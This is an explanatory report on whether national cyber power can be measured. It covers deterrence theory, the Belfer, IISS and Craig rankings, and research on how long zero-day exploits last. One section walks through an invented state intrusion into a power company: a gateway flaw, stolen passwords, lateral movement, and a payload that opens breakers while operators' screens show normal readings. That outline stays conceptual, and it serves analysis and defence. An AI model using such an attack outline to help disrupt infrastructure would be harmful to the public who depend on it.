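# Cyber power as a precedent for strategic balances that resist measurement

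## What is a strategic balance, and what is a cyber capability?

A strategic balance is the relative ability of rival states to harm or defeat one another, as each of them judges it. The study of such balances developed around the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles, bombers and submarines and argued over what the counts meant. States now also compete through computer networks. Cyber power is a state's ability to reach its goals through those networks, by defence, espionage or attack, and nobody has a count of it that rivals would accept. Several institutes publish rankings, but they use proxies, counting something observable in place of a capability that outsiders cannot see. Governments have lived with this uncertainty for decades, so cyberspace may be a precedent for other rivalries that are hard to measure, including the one over artificial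 intelligence.

The definition includes judgement because leaders act on the balance they believe exists. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that American officials had examined a plan for a nuclear first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. According to Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, the news seems to have stirred fears that Washington was eager to exploit its lead, and partly explains Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba. On this account, he was responding to news of American planning rather than to a new American weapon.

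Parity is a balance in which neither rival has an advantage it could use decisively. It does not require equal numbers. A state with a few hundred warheads may be at parity with one that has thousands, if enough of the smaller force would survive a first strike to make the attack ruinous for the attacker.

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither rival has a strong reason to strike first or to race for advantage. Officials often use the phrase more loosely, to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states or general harmony in a region, and Acton complains that this leaves people arguing at cross purposes. The narrow sense combines crisis stability and arms race stability, and Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* still defines the term this way. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when tension is high. The economist Thomas Schelling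 gave the first long account of it in 1960, explaining that if striking first brings an advantage, each side's fear that the other is about to strike becomes a reason to strike. Arms race stability means that neither side feels driven to build more weapons. Acton traces both kinds of instability to the fear of a first strike, which may lead a state to fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours, or add to its arsenal over years.

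A strategic balance can have parity without stability, or stability without parity. Soviet and American negotiators in the 1970s worked from a formula of "equality and equal security", which Arbatov (2023), in *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability*, calls amorphous and subjective. By the end of the next decade they had turned to stability instead. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990) says the two governments sought agreements that would "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike", and it lists transparency and predictability alongside stability as goals. Acton notes, however, that much Chinese writing treats balance and symmetry as part of what strategic stability means, and so doubts that the concept fits the unequal relationship between China and the United States.

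Deterrence is the effort to discourage an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, while deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, so that the attacker sees no point in trying. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* applies this distinction to the placement of American forces, where the ability to reinforce an ally quickly signals denial and extra strike aircraft or missiles signal punishment. In cyberspace, a well-defended network that its owner can restore within hours is a form of denial, and a threat of sanctions or military retaliation is a form of punishment. In a letter report on deterring cyberattacks, the National Research Council (2010) observed that denial is difficult wherever attackers generally have an advantage over defenders, as its committee believed they did in cyberspace.

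### Why rivals want to know the balance

Misjudging relative strength is a standard explanation of war. In *The Causes of War*, the historian Geoffrey Blainey described war as "a dispute about measurements" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1973) and argued that peace comes when fighting has brought the two sides to rough agreement about their strength. According to a Hoover Institution essay, he was struck most by how optimistic leaders were as they began wars, a pattern he found across three centuries. Blainey concluded that a clear preponderance of power protects peace better than parity does, presumably because an even balance lets both sides hope to win.

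Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put the argument in the form of a bargaining problem. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting it. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100 points and that a war would cost each of them 10. If both put state A's chance of victory at 50 per cent, fighting is worth 40 points to each, and any peaceful division that gives A between 40 and 60 leaves both better off. Now let A put its own chance at 70 per cent while B puts A's chance at only 40. A will accept no less than 60, B will concede no more than 50, and no settlement exists that both prefer to war. With the stake set at 1, a bargain is available only if

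p_A − p_B < c_A + c_B

where p_A and p_B are the two sides' estimates of the probability that A wins, and c_A and c_B are their costs of fighting. The more the estimates diverge, the smaller the room for a deal.

Fearon argues that the two governments do not simply share what they know because each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it because disclosure would leave its forces more exposed. Rivals know this and discount what they hear. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans against Serbia. Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning did little to change minds in Berlin.

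Fearon also corrected Blainey by arguing that knowing the balance removes only one cause of war. Two states that agree entirely about who would win may still go to war because one misjudges how much the other cares about the issue or how much pain it will bear. July 1914 is mostly a case of this type.

Governments have long valued knowing what their rivals can do. In the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to measure military cyber power*, Nigel Inkster of the International Institute for Strategic Studies argues that the Cold War left behind a culture of deterrence that depends on each side's awareness of the other's capabilities, and that cyberspace has badly complicated it.

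Missile forces are easier to observe than cyber forces. The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, point out that Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square for foreign attachés and let satellites watch their missile and submarine bases. Being seen did little to weaken the missiles, because an enemy who knows all about a missile still cannot reliably stop it, and one that gets through can destroy a capital. Counts were never perfect, partly because mobile launchers are hard to track, but they gave the Soviet and American governments a rough and frightening idea of what a war would do. Perkovich and Levite, in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a 2017 book of analogies for cyber conflict, observe that air bases and navies are in plain view, but outsiders cannot easily see cyber assets being developed, deployed or often even used. Spending on cyber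 weapons does not leave a stock of hardware to count either. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* notes that the cost of conventional weapons lies largely in buying them, while the cost of cyber weapons lies largely in research and development.

### The parts of a cyber capability

A cyber capability consists of the people, tools, knowledge and network access that let a state carry out a cyber operation. The National Academies divide an operation into a vulnerability, access to it and a payload, and compare it to breaking into a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick, access is a way of reaching the cabinet, and the payload is whatever the intruder does once the drawer is open. It helps to separate out a fourth part, the exploit, which corresponds to the lockpick.

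Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to be able to cut the power to a city supplied by a single electricity company. The company's engineers log in from home through a gateway, a computer that sits between the internet and the company's own network. The gateway's software has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets a request built in a particular way get past the password check. If the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day because the defender has had zero days to fix it. A publicly known flaw may be nearly as useful, because administrators sometimes delay installing a fix for fear that it will break a program they depend on. The service could also do without a software flaw if a careless setting leaves the gateway open or an employee will take a bribe.

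The exploit is the code that uses the flaw. Here it sends the specially built request and gives the intruders control of the gateway. It should work against any organisation that runs the same version of the software, whether a power company or a bank.

Access is a foothold in the target's system. Control of the gateway gives the service its first foothold, but the gateway does not switch anything off. The intruders steal an engineer's password, move into the office network, and after some weeks find the machine that links it to the control network, where computers open and close circuit breakers. Gaining access can be much harder than finding a flaw. A target with no internet connection, such as the electronics aboard a fighter aircraft, generally requires close access, in which someone plants hardware or software near the system or in its supply chain. Access may also be intermittent. The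 National Academies give the example of a submarine whose office network connects to the internet only while the vessel is in port.

The payload is the code that causes the intended effect. In the invented case, it opens the breakers at several substations at a chosen hour while the operators' screens still show normal readings. It has to fit the equipment this company uses, and small details of configuration can change the result, so a careful service would rehearse on the same equipment. The foothold and the payload are useful only against this company, while the flaw and the exploit might be useful against thousands of organisations. Anyone counting this capability would first have to decide which of the four to count.

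### Espionage, disruption and pre-positioning

The service can now use its access in several ways. If the payload copies contracts, emails and network diagrams and sends them back to the service, the operation is espionage. If it opens the breakers tonight, the operation is a disruptive attack. If the service does neither and keeps its access for use in a later conflict, the operation is pre-positioning.

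Cyber espionage and sabotage involve the same steps until the payload runs. Both need a flaw, an exploit and a stolen password. A diagram of a control network is useful as intelligence, but someone planning a blackout would need it too. The National Research Council's letter report concluded that attack and espionage differ technically only in the payload, that the target may therefore struggle to tell them apart, and that a neutral word, "cyberintrusion", was needed for hostile activity of unknown purpose. Even finding the payload may not reveal the intruders' purpose, because the first code they install can be just a tool for scanning the system and a channel for fetching other code later.

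An intruder and its victim can disagree in good faith about whether a cyberattack has happened. According to the National Academies' chapter, the intruder may reasonably think no attack has taken place until code does damage, while the victim may reasonably date the attack from when the intruder planted the code. In quiet times this disagreement is tolerable, and states mostly treat discovered spying as normal. Perkovich and Levite worry that in a crisis, a government that finds an intruder in its military command systems could mistake an attempt to gather early warning for the start of an attack, and feel pressure to use its forces while it still can.

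American agencies are confident that pre-positioning is a real practice. In February 2024 the United States and allied governments warned about Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers they attribute to the Chinese state. The joint advisory, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, names communications, energy, transport and water organisations among the victims, including some on the Pacific island of Guam. The US agencies judged with high confidence that the group was placing itself on office networks to reach the systems that run physical equipment. TSA's accompanying announcement, *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024), described a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage towards pre-positioning. The agencies based their judgement on the group's choice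 of targets and pattern of behaviour, which did not fit ordinary intelligence gathering. A single water utility examining its own network would probably have had much weaker evidence for that conclusion.

Whether anyone can know the balance between cyber powers depends on three properties of cyber capabilities. First, they are secret: states conceal their tools, skills and footholds. Second, they are transitory, and tend to lose their effect as the owners of target systems patch or change those systems. Third, they are often lost once revealed, because a rival that has seen a capability can neutralise it, which is called the disclosure problem.

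## How do national cyber power indices work, and can they be trusted?

Researchers rank states by cyber power despite the secrecy around it. One widely cited ranking comes from the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard University. Its second edition, *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), scored 30 states using only public information. The United States came first, followed by China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Netherlands, South Korea, Vietnam, France and Iran. Israel, which has a strong reputation for hacking, came 19th, eleven places below Vietnam. Results like these follow from how the team built the index.

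### How the Belfer index produces a score

The team counts much more than the ability to attack as cyber power. A state has cyber power, on its definition, when it uses cyber capabilities effectively to achieve national objectives, and the team lists eight of these:

- monitoring domestic groups
- defending the country's own networks
- controlling the information that people see, at home and abroad
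- collecting foreign intelligence
- growing the national technology industry
- destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure
- shaping international norms and technical standards
- amassing wealth, for instance through theft or ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays

The state that pursues the most objectives with the most means therefore ranks first, and the team calls it the most "comprehensive" cyber power. A state that excelled at sabotage but did nothing else would rank low.

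For each objective, the team first measures capability. It uses 29 indicators, including the number of people in military cyber units, the number of cyberattacks that outsiders have publicly attributed to the state, patent applications, computer infection rates, and the share of the population online. Only some of these measure cyber power directly, and the rest are proxies.

These indicators come in different units, so the team rescales each one by a method called min-max normalisation:

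rescaled value = (state's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest of the 30 states gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Suppose the smallest military cyber force has 100 people and the largest has 6,100. A state with 1,600 people then gets 1,500 / 6,000, or 0.25. The scores are relative, so if the largest force had 60,100 people, the same state would get only 0.025 with a force of the same size. Where a low figure is good, as with infection rates, the team reverses the scale so that a higher score always means more power.

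The team then averages the rescaled indicators for each objective. Many indicators count toward several objectives. Publicly attributed attacks, for example, feed the scores for foreign intelligence, industrial gain, surveillance, information control and destruction, so a state with a long record of known attacks scores higher on all five. Voo and colleagues say they deliberately counted indicators more than once because one capability can serve many ends.

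The team then judges intent, mostly from official documents and statements. For destructive operations, it asks five yes-or-no questions. The first three are whether the state's military plans, military cyber unit and intelligence agency each acknowledge a destructive capability. The fourth is whether the objective appears in more than one national strategy, and the fifth is whether public records attribute at least one such attack to the state. For some objectives, the team also scores the quality of the national cyber strategy. A general overview of threats scores one point, a plan with both a timetable and criteria for success scores five, and an out-of-date strategy scores minus one.

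Finally, the team multiplies capability (C) by intent (I) for each objective and adds up the eight results:

score = C₁I₁ + C₂I₂ + … + C₈I₈

Voo and colleagues treat intent as a weight. They assume that a state will invest in and use its capabilities in a field only if it shows a fairly high intent to do so. That is reasonable for fields like technical standards, where governments have little reason to hide their interest, but much weaker for sabotage, because a government can be serious about sabotage and never mention it.

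### Secrecy lowers a score twice

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the losses compound when a state hides both. A state with a true capability of 0.60 for some objective and a true intent of 0.80 should score 0.48. If outsiders can find evidence for only 0.40 on each scale, it scores 0.16. The state has hidden a third of its capability and half of its intent, but it has lost two-thirds of its score. If the index averaged the two numbers instead, the score would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, a loss of about 43 per cent. A state that shows a fraction v of both quantities receives v² of the score it deserves, so hiding half of each leaves it with a quarter.

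Openness, by contrast, raises a state's score. In 2022 the United Kingdom ranked first of the 30 states for intent to conduct destructive operations and Australia ranked second, ahead of the United States, Israel and Russia. China was ninth. The UK and Australia probably ranked above Russia and China because they were more willing to discuss such operations, not because they were keener to conduct them. The UK had publicly acknowledged an offensive cyber capability in 2015. On destructive capability, where acknowledgement counts for less, the UK came 16th and Australia 26th.

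Counting attacks creates a stranger incentive. An undetected operation adds nothing to a state's score, while one that investigators expose and attribute raises both capability and intent, so a busy but careless intelligence service can outscore a stealthy one. Voo and colleagues accept that the most sophisticated operations do not always become public, because victims may not notice them, admit to them, or be able to tell who was responsible.

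The National Cyber Power Index 2022 acknowledges that states choosing to be opaque will rank too low. It says that most states probably conceal covert or military capabilities, particularly China, Israel, Iran and North Korea, and calls its framework and index "only a tip of the iceberg" for understanding what states intend and can do. China and Iran still made the top ten, probably because outsiders have attributed so many operations to them.

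Russia's score for amassing wealth shows how much an index can miss. Voo and colleagues added this objective in 2022 and measured capability by counting financially motivated attacks in public databases. Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored above zero, although investigators have traced several prominent ransomware groups to Russia and other Russian-speaking countries. Voo and colleagues call Russia's score an anomaly. The Russian government has never declared that it raises money by hacking, and the team did not count the close ties between criminal groups and the state.

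### Missing data and sudden movements

When the team could not find a figure it needed for the scores, it estimated one from states of similar size, wealth and location or from a related indicator. It did this for the military cyber staffing of nine of the 30 states: North Korea, Egypt, India, Lithuania, Malaysia, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Vietnam. The team's rule was to drop any indicator for which it had real data on fewer than 21 states, so staffing only just qualified. The size of national standards bodies should have been dropped, because the team lists estimates for ten states, including China, Russia and Israel. North Korea appears in every row of the team's table of estimates. For the first edition, *National Cyber Power Index 2020*, Voo, Hemani and colleagues (2020) asked several experts to assess North Korea because they could find no reliable measurements for many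 of its capabilities.

Experts who discussed the 2020 edition at workshops also objected to how it counted attacks, because a crude attack earned a state as much as a highly sophisticated one. The team agreed and, for 2022, added a second database that covers attacks on government agencies and on defence and technology companies, as well as economic crimes with losses above a million dollars. This separates some costly attacks from trivial ones, but the team concluded that it could not judge an attack's technical complexity from public data. The intent score still depends on whether a state has carried out at least one attributed attack. The team also argues, sensibly, that measuring complexity would not settle the matter, because a competent attacker uses only as much sophistication as the job requires.

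With inputs like these, the rankings jump about. Between 2020 and 2022:

- Iran rose from 22nd to 10th. Its capability ranking went from 28th to 15th, helped by the new wealth objective, on which it came third.
- Ukraine rose from 29th to 12th, mostly because its intent ranking went from 21st to 6th.
- Vietnam rose from 20th to 8th. Its capability ranking held steady, while its intent ranking went from 16th to 3rd.
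- Israel fell from 11th to 19th.

Israel's drop in the rankings between 2020 and 2022 does not show that it got worse at hacking. The 2022 edition warns against reading it as a linear step from 2020, and explains that a state usually drops because new public data have appeared about others. Changes in rank therefore partly reflect what governments published and what investigators exposed.

Vietnam's rise has a real basis, because the country has good reasons to want cyber power. ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, describes a ruling party that wants cyber capabilities to monitor and counter online criticism, and a military that regards cyberspace as a battlefield alongside land, sea, air and space. In July 2016, two weeks after an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, hackers believed to be Chinese took over the flight information screens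 at Vietnam's two major airports. RUSI's *Cyber Capabilities in the Indo-Pacific* mentions a Vietnam-linked group, APT32, that has targeted human rights defenders inside the country. But the 2022 index puts Vietnam second of 30 in surveillance capability, 29th in commercial technology and last in defence. Its eighth place overall means that it pursues many aims through computers, not that it would be the eighth most dangerous opponent in a cyber conflict.

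### The IISS assessments: judgement instead of arithmetic

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, assesses cyber power without a formula. Its *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* covered 15 states in 2021 and ten more in a second volume in 2023. Each state has a chapter with seven headings, which cover its strategy and military doctrine, how it governs and commands its cyber forces, its ability to gather intelligence through networks, how much it gains from digital technology and how exposed that leaves it, how well it protects its systems and recovers from attacks, its influence on international cyber affairs, and its ability to attack.

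They then sorted the states into three tiers. According to the summary in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*, first-tier states have world-leading strengths, and second-tier states have such strengths only in some categories. Third-tier states have strengths or potential strengths in some categories and significant weaknesses in others.

The United States is alone in the first tier. According to Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising*, the 2021 volume put Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom in the second tier, and India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea and Vietnam in the third. The volume described China as the best placed to join the United States, but its core cyber defences as weak by comparison. Of the ten states added in 2023, Germany and the Netherlands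 were the strongest. The researchers praised Singapore and Estonia for their security practices, but thought their intelligence capabilities too modest and their domestic technology industries too small for them to be world leaders.

The chapter on the United Kingdom shows how the researchers reach such judgements. To assess GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, they point to its history of detecting and disrupting hostile activity and to "many hints" in the documents leaked by the American contractor Edward Snowden. From the same material they consider it "safe to assume" that the country still has a world-leading ability in codes and codebreaking. The publication they presume to be the most important on British military cyber doctrine is classified. As evidence of good cyber security, they cite the UK's first place among 175 countries in the 2018 Global Cybersecurity Index of the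 International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. But the ITU builds that index on what member states report about themselves, as Voo and colleagues observed in 2020, so this evidence rests partly on the UK's own account.

An experienced analyst can make allowances for a government's silence in a way that a formula cannot. The IISS credited Israel with significant offensive capability, and could do so regardless of how Israel scored on published documents. But readers cannot retrace the reasoning behind such judgments. In OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power*, the analyst Emilio Iasiello objected that the IISS had not stated its assumptions or explained which kinds of information it relied on most. He also doubted that some of its conclusions followed from the evidence. For example, a government that publishes a cyber strategy is better placed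 to improve its security, but may suffer the same attacks as before.

The IISS uses a narrower method in *The Military Balance*, its annual survey of the world's armed forces. According to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Offence and defence of major cyber powers*, the 2020 edition was the first to set out the factors the institute considers useful for understanding military cyber capability. The method mainly covers active-duty forces responsible for cyberspace operations, and it uses few indicators because so little information is available. The institute explains the method in *Military cyber capabilities* and accepts there that a full account of national cyber power would also have to include civilian bodies. This limit matters a great deal for a country like the UK, whose National Cyber Force combines parts of the armed forces with parts of GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service.

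### Where the two assessments disagree

The Belfer ranking and the IISS tiers agree more often than they conflict. Fourteen states appear in both the 2022 Belfer index and the first IISS volume, and the United States leads in each. Pairing every IISS second-tier state with every third-tier state gives 42 pairs, and the Belfer index ranks the second-tier state higher in 35 of them. If the two assessments were unrelated, the expected number would be 21. Part of the agreement may arise because both teams read the same public strategies and favour states with large technology industries.

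The Belfer index and the IISS tiers put seven pairs of countries in opposite orders, and four of those pairs include Israel. The Belfer index ranks Israel below Vietnam, Iran, North Korea and Japan, while the IISS places all four a tier below Israel. In the other three pairs, the Belfer index ranks Vietnam and Iran above Canada, and Vietnam above France.

Israel ranks low in the Belfer index because it is secretive and because the index is so broad. It placed fifth in intelligence capability and seventh in defence, which fits its reputation. But it came 23rd in destructive capability, behind Brazil, Malaysia and Switzerland, almost certainly because of what it conceals. A state also loses points for every objective it seems not to pursue, and Israel came 29th of 30 in its intent to control information and 25th in its intent to strengthen its defences. In *Israel*, by contrast, the specialists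 Cohen and Freilich (2024) examine the country directly and call it a global cyber power.

The Israeli case matters because Israel and Iran are rivals. The Belfer index ranked Israel eleven places ahead of Iran in 2020 but nine places behind it in 2022, while the IISS put Israel a tier above Iran in 2021. An official who wanted to know which country was stronger could find support for either answer, depending on the publication and the year.

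Assessments of North Korea also differ. In-Bum Chun, a retired South Korean general quoted by Breaking Defense, called it "a cyber power". The IISS found its techniques relatively basic and its domestic defences among the weakest in the world, and said it was the hardest of the 15 states to analyse. Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon official who co-directed the Belfer Center, wrote in the foreword to the 2020 index that many people would instinctively rate North Korea highly, but that a closer look shows it is weak in many key areas. The 2022 index ranked it 14th, just behind Canada.

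### Counting resources instead of attacks

Another approach is to leave attacks out altogether. For a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, Craig (2020) compiled data on 194 states from 2000 to 2017. He argued that frequent attacks from a country do not show that its capabilities are advanced, because a record of attacks reflects political motives as much as skill, and a capable state may choose not to attack. Iasiello, in OODA Loop, argued instead that the effects of attributed operations are the only real way to measure cyber power at present, though he conceded that they show only what is known. Craig's argument is stronger if the aim is to know what a state could do, although Iasiello's measure has the advantage of being based on events that happened.

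Craig separated latent from active capabilities. Latent capabilities are resources in society that a government can draw on, such as programming skill, knowledge of computer science, software companies and secure infrastructure. Active capabilities are institutions that governments have set up: a military unit for computer network operations, a national team that responds to security incidents, or a national cyber security strategy. For each year, he recorded whether a state had each of these three. He recorded a capability as present only if he found an official source or two independent ones, and as absent if he found nothing. A well-hidden unit would therefore be recorded as absent, although he did find evidence for states as secretive as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

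His ranking of latent capability combines results at the international olympiads in informatics and mathematics, which are competitions for school pupils, with output of computer science articles. For the olympiads, he counted a gold medal as 1, a silver as 0.5 and a bronze as 0.25, and averaged the results over three years. For the articles, he multiplied each country's total by its articles per person so that large populations would not dominate. He then converted both measures to a scale on which 50 is the average for all states and 10 points is one standard deviation, and took their mean. In 2018 the United States scored 103, more than five standard deviations above average, and China scored 85. Russia came 11th, North Korea 12th, Vietnam 17th and Israel 24th.

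School competitions are an unusual measure of military potential, but Craig cites evidence that North Korea trains its best mathematics students as government hackers. His statistics also suggest that the latent measures are relevant. Olympiad results were above average in 84 per cent of the cases where a state had a military cyber unit in a given year, compared with 24 per cent of the cases where it did not. The gap was wider for journal output, at 74 per cent against 9. These figures do not establish that talent produces military units, because rich countries with good universities may be more likely to have all of these things.

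The measure has obvious weaknesses. North Korea ranks 12th almost entirely because of its pupils' medals, since it has just nine computer science articles in the data for that year. The ranking barely reflects Israel's high-technology economy. Craig's own figures show that information and communications services made up 43 per cent of Israel's service exports in 2016, but the ranking does not count exports.

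| State | Voo and colleagues, 2022 rank (of 30) | IISS, 2021 tier | Craig, 2018 latent rank (of 126) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Russia | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| Iran | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| Canada | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| North Korea | 14 | 3 | 12 |
| Israel | 19 | 2 | 24 |

The columns agree on the United States and China but on little else. Craig also compared his ranking with two indices of how well countries prepare against cyber threats. It correlated at 0.58 with the ITU's index, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and at 0.42 with the National Cyber Security Index, whose top five were Greece, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Spain and Lithuania. These correlations are weak to moderate, although a casual reader might think all three indices measure the same thing.

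### Does a high score predict anything?

An index can be useful even if outsiders cannot check its inputs, provided that its scores predict how states behave. Ruohonen (2020), in *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?*, tested this with the data behind the first Belfer index, covering 29 states. Drawing on the theory that states in an anarchic world look after their own power, he expected states to cooperate less on cyber security if they had more military cyber capability, or if they had demonstrated their power through attacks or published military strategies. He expected small states to cooperate more. He measured cooperation by the international cyber agreements a state had joined and by its support for international norms.

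Ruohonen rejected all three hypotheses. Military capability had a statistically significant negative correlation with support for norms (−0.48), but its effect was tiny in a regression that included the other variables. Demonstrated power and small size had no detectable effect on either measure. When he used the Belfer team's own capability and intent scores instead, capability was positively related to cooperation, the opposite of what he expected, but the effect was small. This relationship may be partly circular, because the Belfer capability score, at least in its 2022 version, includes counts of bilateral and multilateral cyber agreements.

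The study is a weak test of the index, as its author more or less admits when he calls it exploratory and says he does not aim to generalise. With 29 states, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.37 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a real but modest effect. The theory might also be wrong while the index is right, since strong states have reasons to seek allies as well as to avoid commitments. Still, the result does not support treating the score as a measure of power with known consequences. Ruohonen also doubted whether counting the offensive cyber technologies that states possess could ever compare to counting nuclear warheads.

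### What the indices measure well

The indices are most reliable when they use information that governments and companies have no reason to hide. Two researchers working separately should agree on whether a state has a national incident response team, when it set up its cyber command, whether its laws cover cybercrime, and how many large technology firms have headquarters there. Craig found that the number of national cyber security strategies grew from one in 2000 to 131 in 2017. He also counted more than 23,000 software companies in the United States in 2016, against about 4,200 in the United Kingdom, which came second. Facts like these help to explain which states can sustain a serious effort over decades, and they help governments see where their own institutions are weak.

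Other indices make more modest claims. The ITU's index covers domestic resilience and is meant to encourage improvement. The Potomac Institute's Cyber Readiness Index examined 125 countries without scoring or ranking them. In 2011 the Economist Intelligence Unit and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published a "cyber power index" of 19 large economies, which relied mainly on economic and resource indicators and left out offensive capability, as Voo and colleagues noted. These modest claims are easier to defend, but the indices are of little use for judging which of two hostile states would prevail. None of the rankings accounts for whom a state would be attacking.

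The comparisons are also less useful because they are old. A Columbia SIPA review of five cyber rankings found the 2011 index and the Potomac Institute's 2015 index the most outdated. The Belfer editions are from 2020 and 2022, and the IISS volumes are from 2021 and 2023. Most of the data in the 2022 Belfer index are from 2021, and the figures for patents and technology imports are from 2019, so in late 2026 most of the data are about five years old. That is tolerable for universities and laws, which change slowly, but much less so for hacking tools.

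None of these measures includes cyber weapons. Ideally, Craig wrote, analysts would count a government's malicious code and zero-days and judge their quality, as they do with warships, tanks and nuclear weapons. He decided that this was close to impossible, because outsiders could see such weapons only by getting into government computers. As an example of outsiders doing so, he cites a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which stole and published a set of US National Security Agency exploits in 2016.

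## Why do cyber weapons expire?

Even if an inspector had full access to a government's exploits, a list of them would soon be out of date. An exploit stops working once the software's maker fixes the flaw and the target installs the fix, even if neither knows the weapon exists. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets calls such weapons transitory and argues that their ability to do harm is temporary to a different degree, and in a different way, from that of other weapons.

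### From flaw to patch

*Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability* (Hall, 2017), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, summarises Smeets's account, in which six events mark the life of a cyber weapon. A programmer writes a flaw into software, someone discovers it, an attacker exploits it, the software's maker becomes aware of it, the public learns of it, and the maker releases a patch. The order can vary, since a maker may find and fix a flaw that no attacker has used. The scheme extends the "window of exposure" that the security specialist Bruce Schneier described in 2000. The window opens when the flaw enters the software and closes with the patch, and the weapon can work only while it is open.

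The parts of a capability can expire separately. In the earlier example of the power company, the exploit might work for years and then fail overnight because the gateway's maker issued an update. The stolen password works until the engineer changes it. The payload becomes useless if the company replaces the substation equipment it was built for, even if the exploit still works. The update would keep new intruders out but would not remove those already inside, so the capability could outlast its exploit.

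Smeets develops six propositions about why some cyber weapons last longer than others. In these propositions, the differences depend on the type of vulnerability, access and payload, and on who is attacking and defending. The payload affects how soon the victim notices the attack. According to Hall, an attack that takes down a whole system shortens the time before the vendor learns of the flaw, while a tool that quietly copies files may go unnoticed for much longer. Attacking more targets makes detection more likely, but a large group of victims will also include some who never install the patch.

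Smeets concludes that the temporary nature of cyber weapons favours great powers. This is probably because a state whose weapons keep expiring needs a permanent staff to replace them, and a rich state can afford one. Hall describes secret weapons that nobody dares to test in case the enemy finds out and patches the flaw, and points out that a wealthy state could rehearse instead on a faithful replica of its target. Smeets adds that military cyber programmes need a different pattern of funding from conventional weapons programmes, and that expiry changes states' incentives to cooperate on offensive operations.

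### How long zero-days last

The best data on how long flaws stay secret come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). Its data are the records of a group of exploit developers, given the name BUSBY, and cover more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The public still did not know about over half of the underlying flaws when the data ended, so Ablon and Bogart used the statistical methods that medical researchers use to estimate life expectancy when many patients are still alive.

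*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, estimated that zero-day flaws last an average of 6.9 years after discovery, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws did not survive 1.5 years, and another quarter survived more than 9.5. These figures are close to what a constant yearly risk would produce. With an average life of 6.9 years, about 13 per cent of the flaws would expire each year, a quarter would be gone after 2.0 years, and a quarter would remain after 9.6. The real flaws expired somewhat faster than that at the start. A typical zero-day thus lasts much longer than the word "perishable" suggests, but its owner cannot be sure that any particular one will last.

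Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference in how long flaws lasted by type of vulnerability, platform, class of exploit, or whether the source code was open or closed. This is some evidence against Smeets's proposition about the type of vulnerability, but it does not refute it, because too few of the flaws had died for the test to detect moderate differences. Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. This supports Smeets's argument about great powers, because a state that relies on buying exploits may have to replace its stock more often than one with its own researchers. But Ablon and Bogart also conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, so small states can enter the competition, even if staying in it is harder.

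A flaw can also expire without anyone finding it. Ablon and Bogart describe flaws that programmers removed by accident when they revised the code, and which remain only in older versions. They call flaws "immortal" if they are in products that the maker no longer updates.

The other way to estimate lifespan is to measure how often two people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a stock of zero-days in a typical year, under 1 per cent in 90 days, and 40 per cent over the 14 years of data. They suggest that private exploit developers and the researchers who report flaws look for different flaws and use different methods.

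Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured how often two different parties reported the same software flaw. They collected 2,679 serious reported vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use. The rediscovery rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox, 21.9 for Android and 3.5 for OpenSSL, where the records are poor. In the best-known case, two teams independently found Heartbleed, a severe OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years. The records miss this rediscovery because OpenSSL credited only one of the teams.

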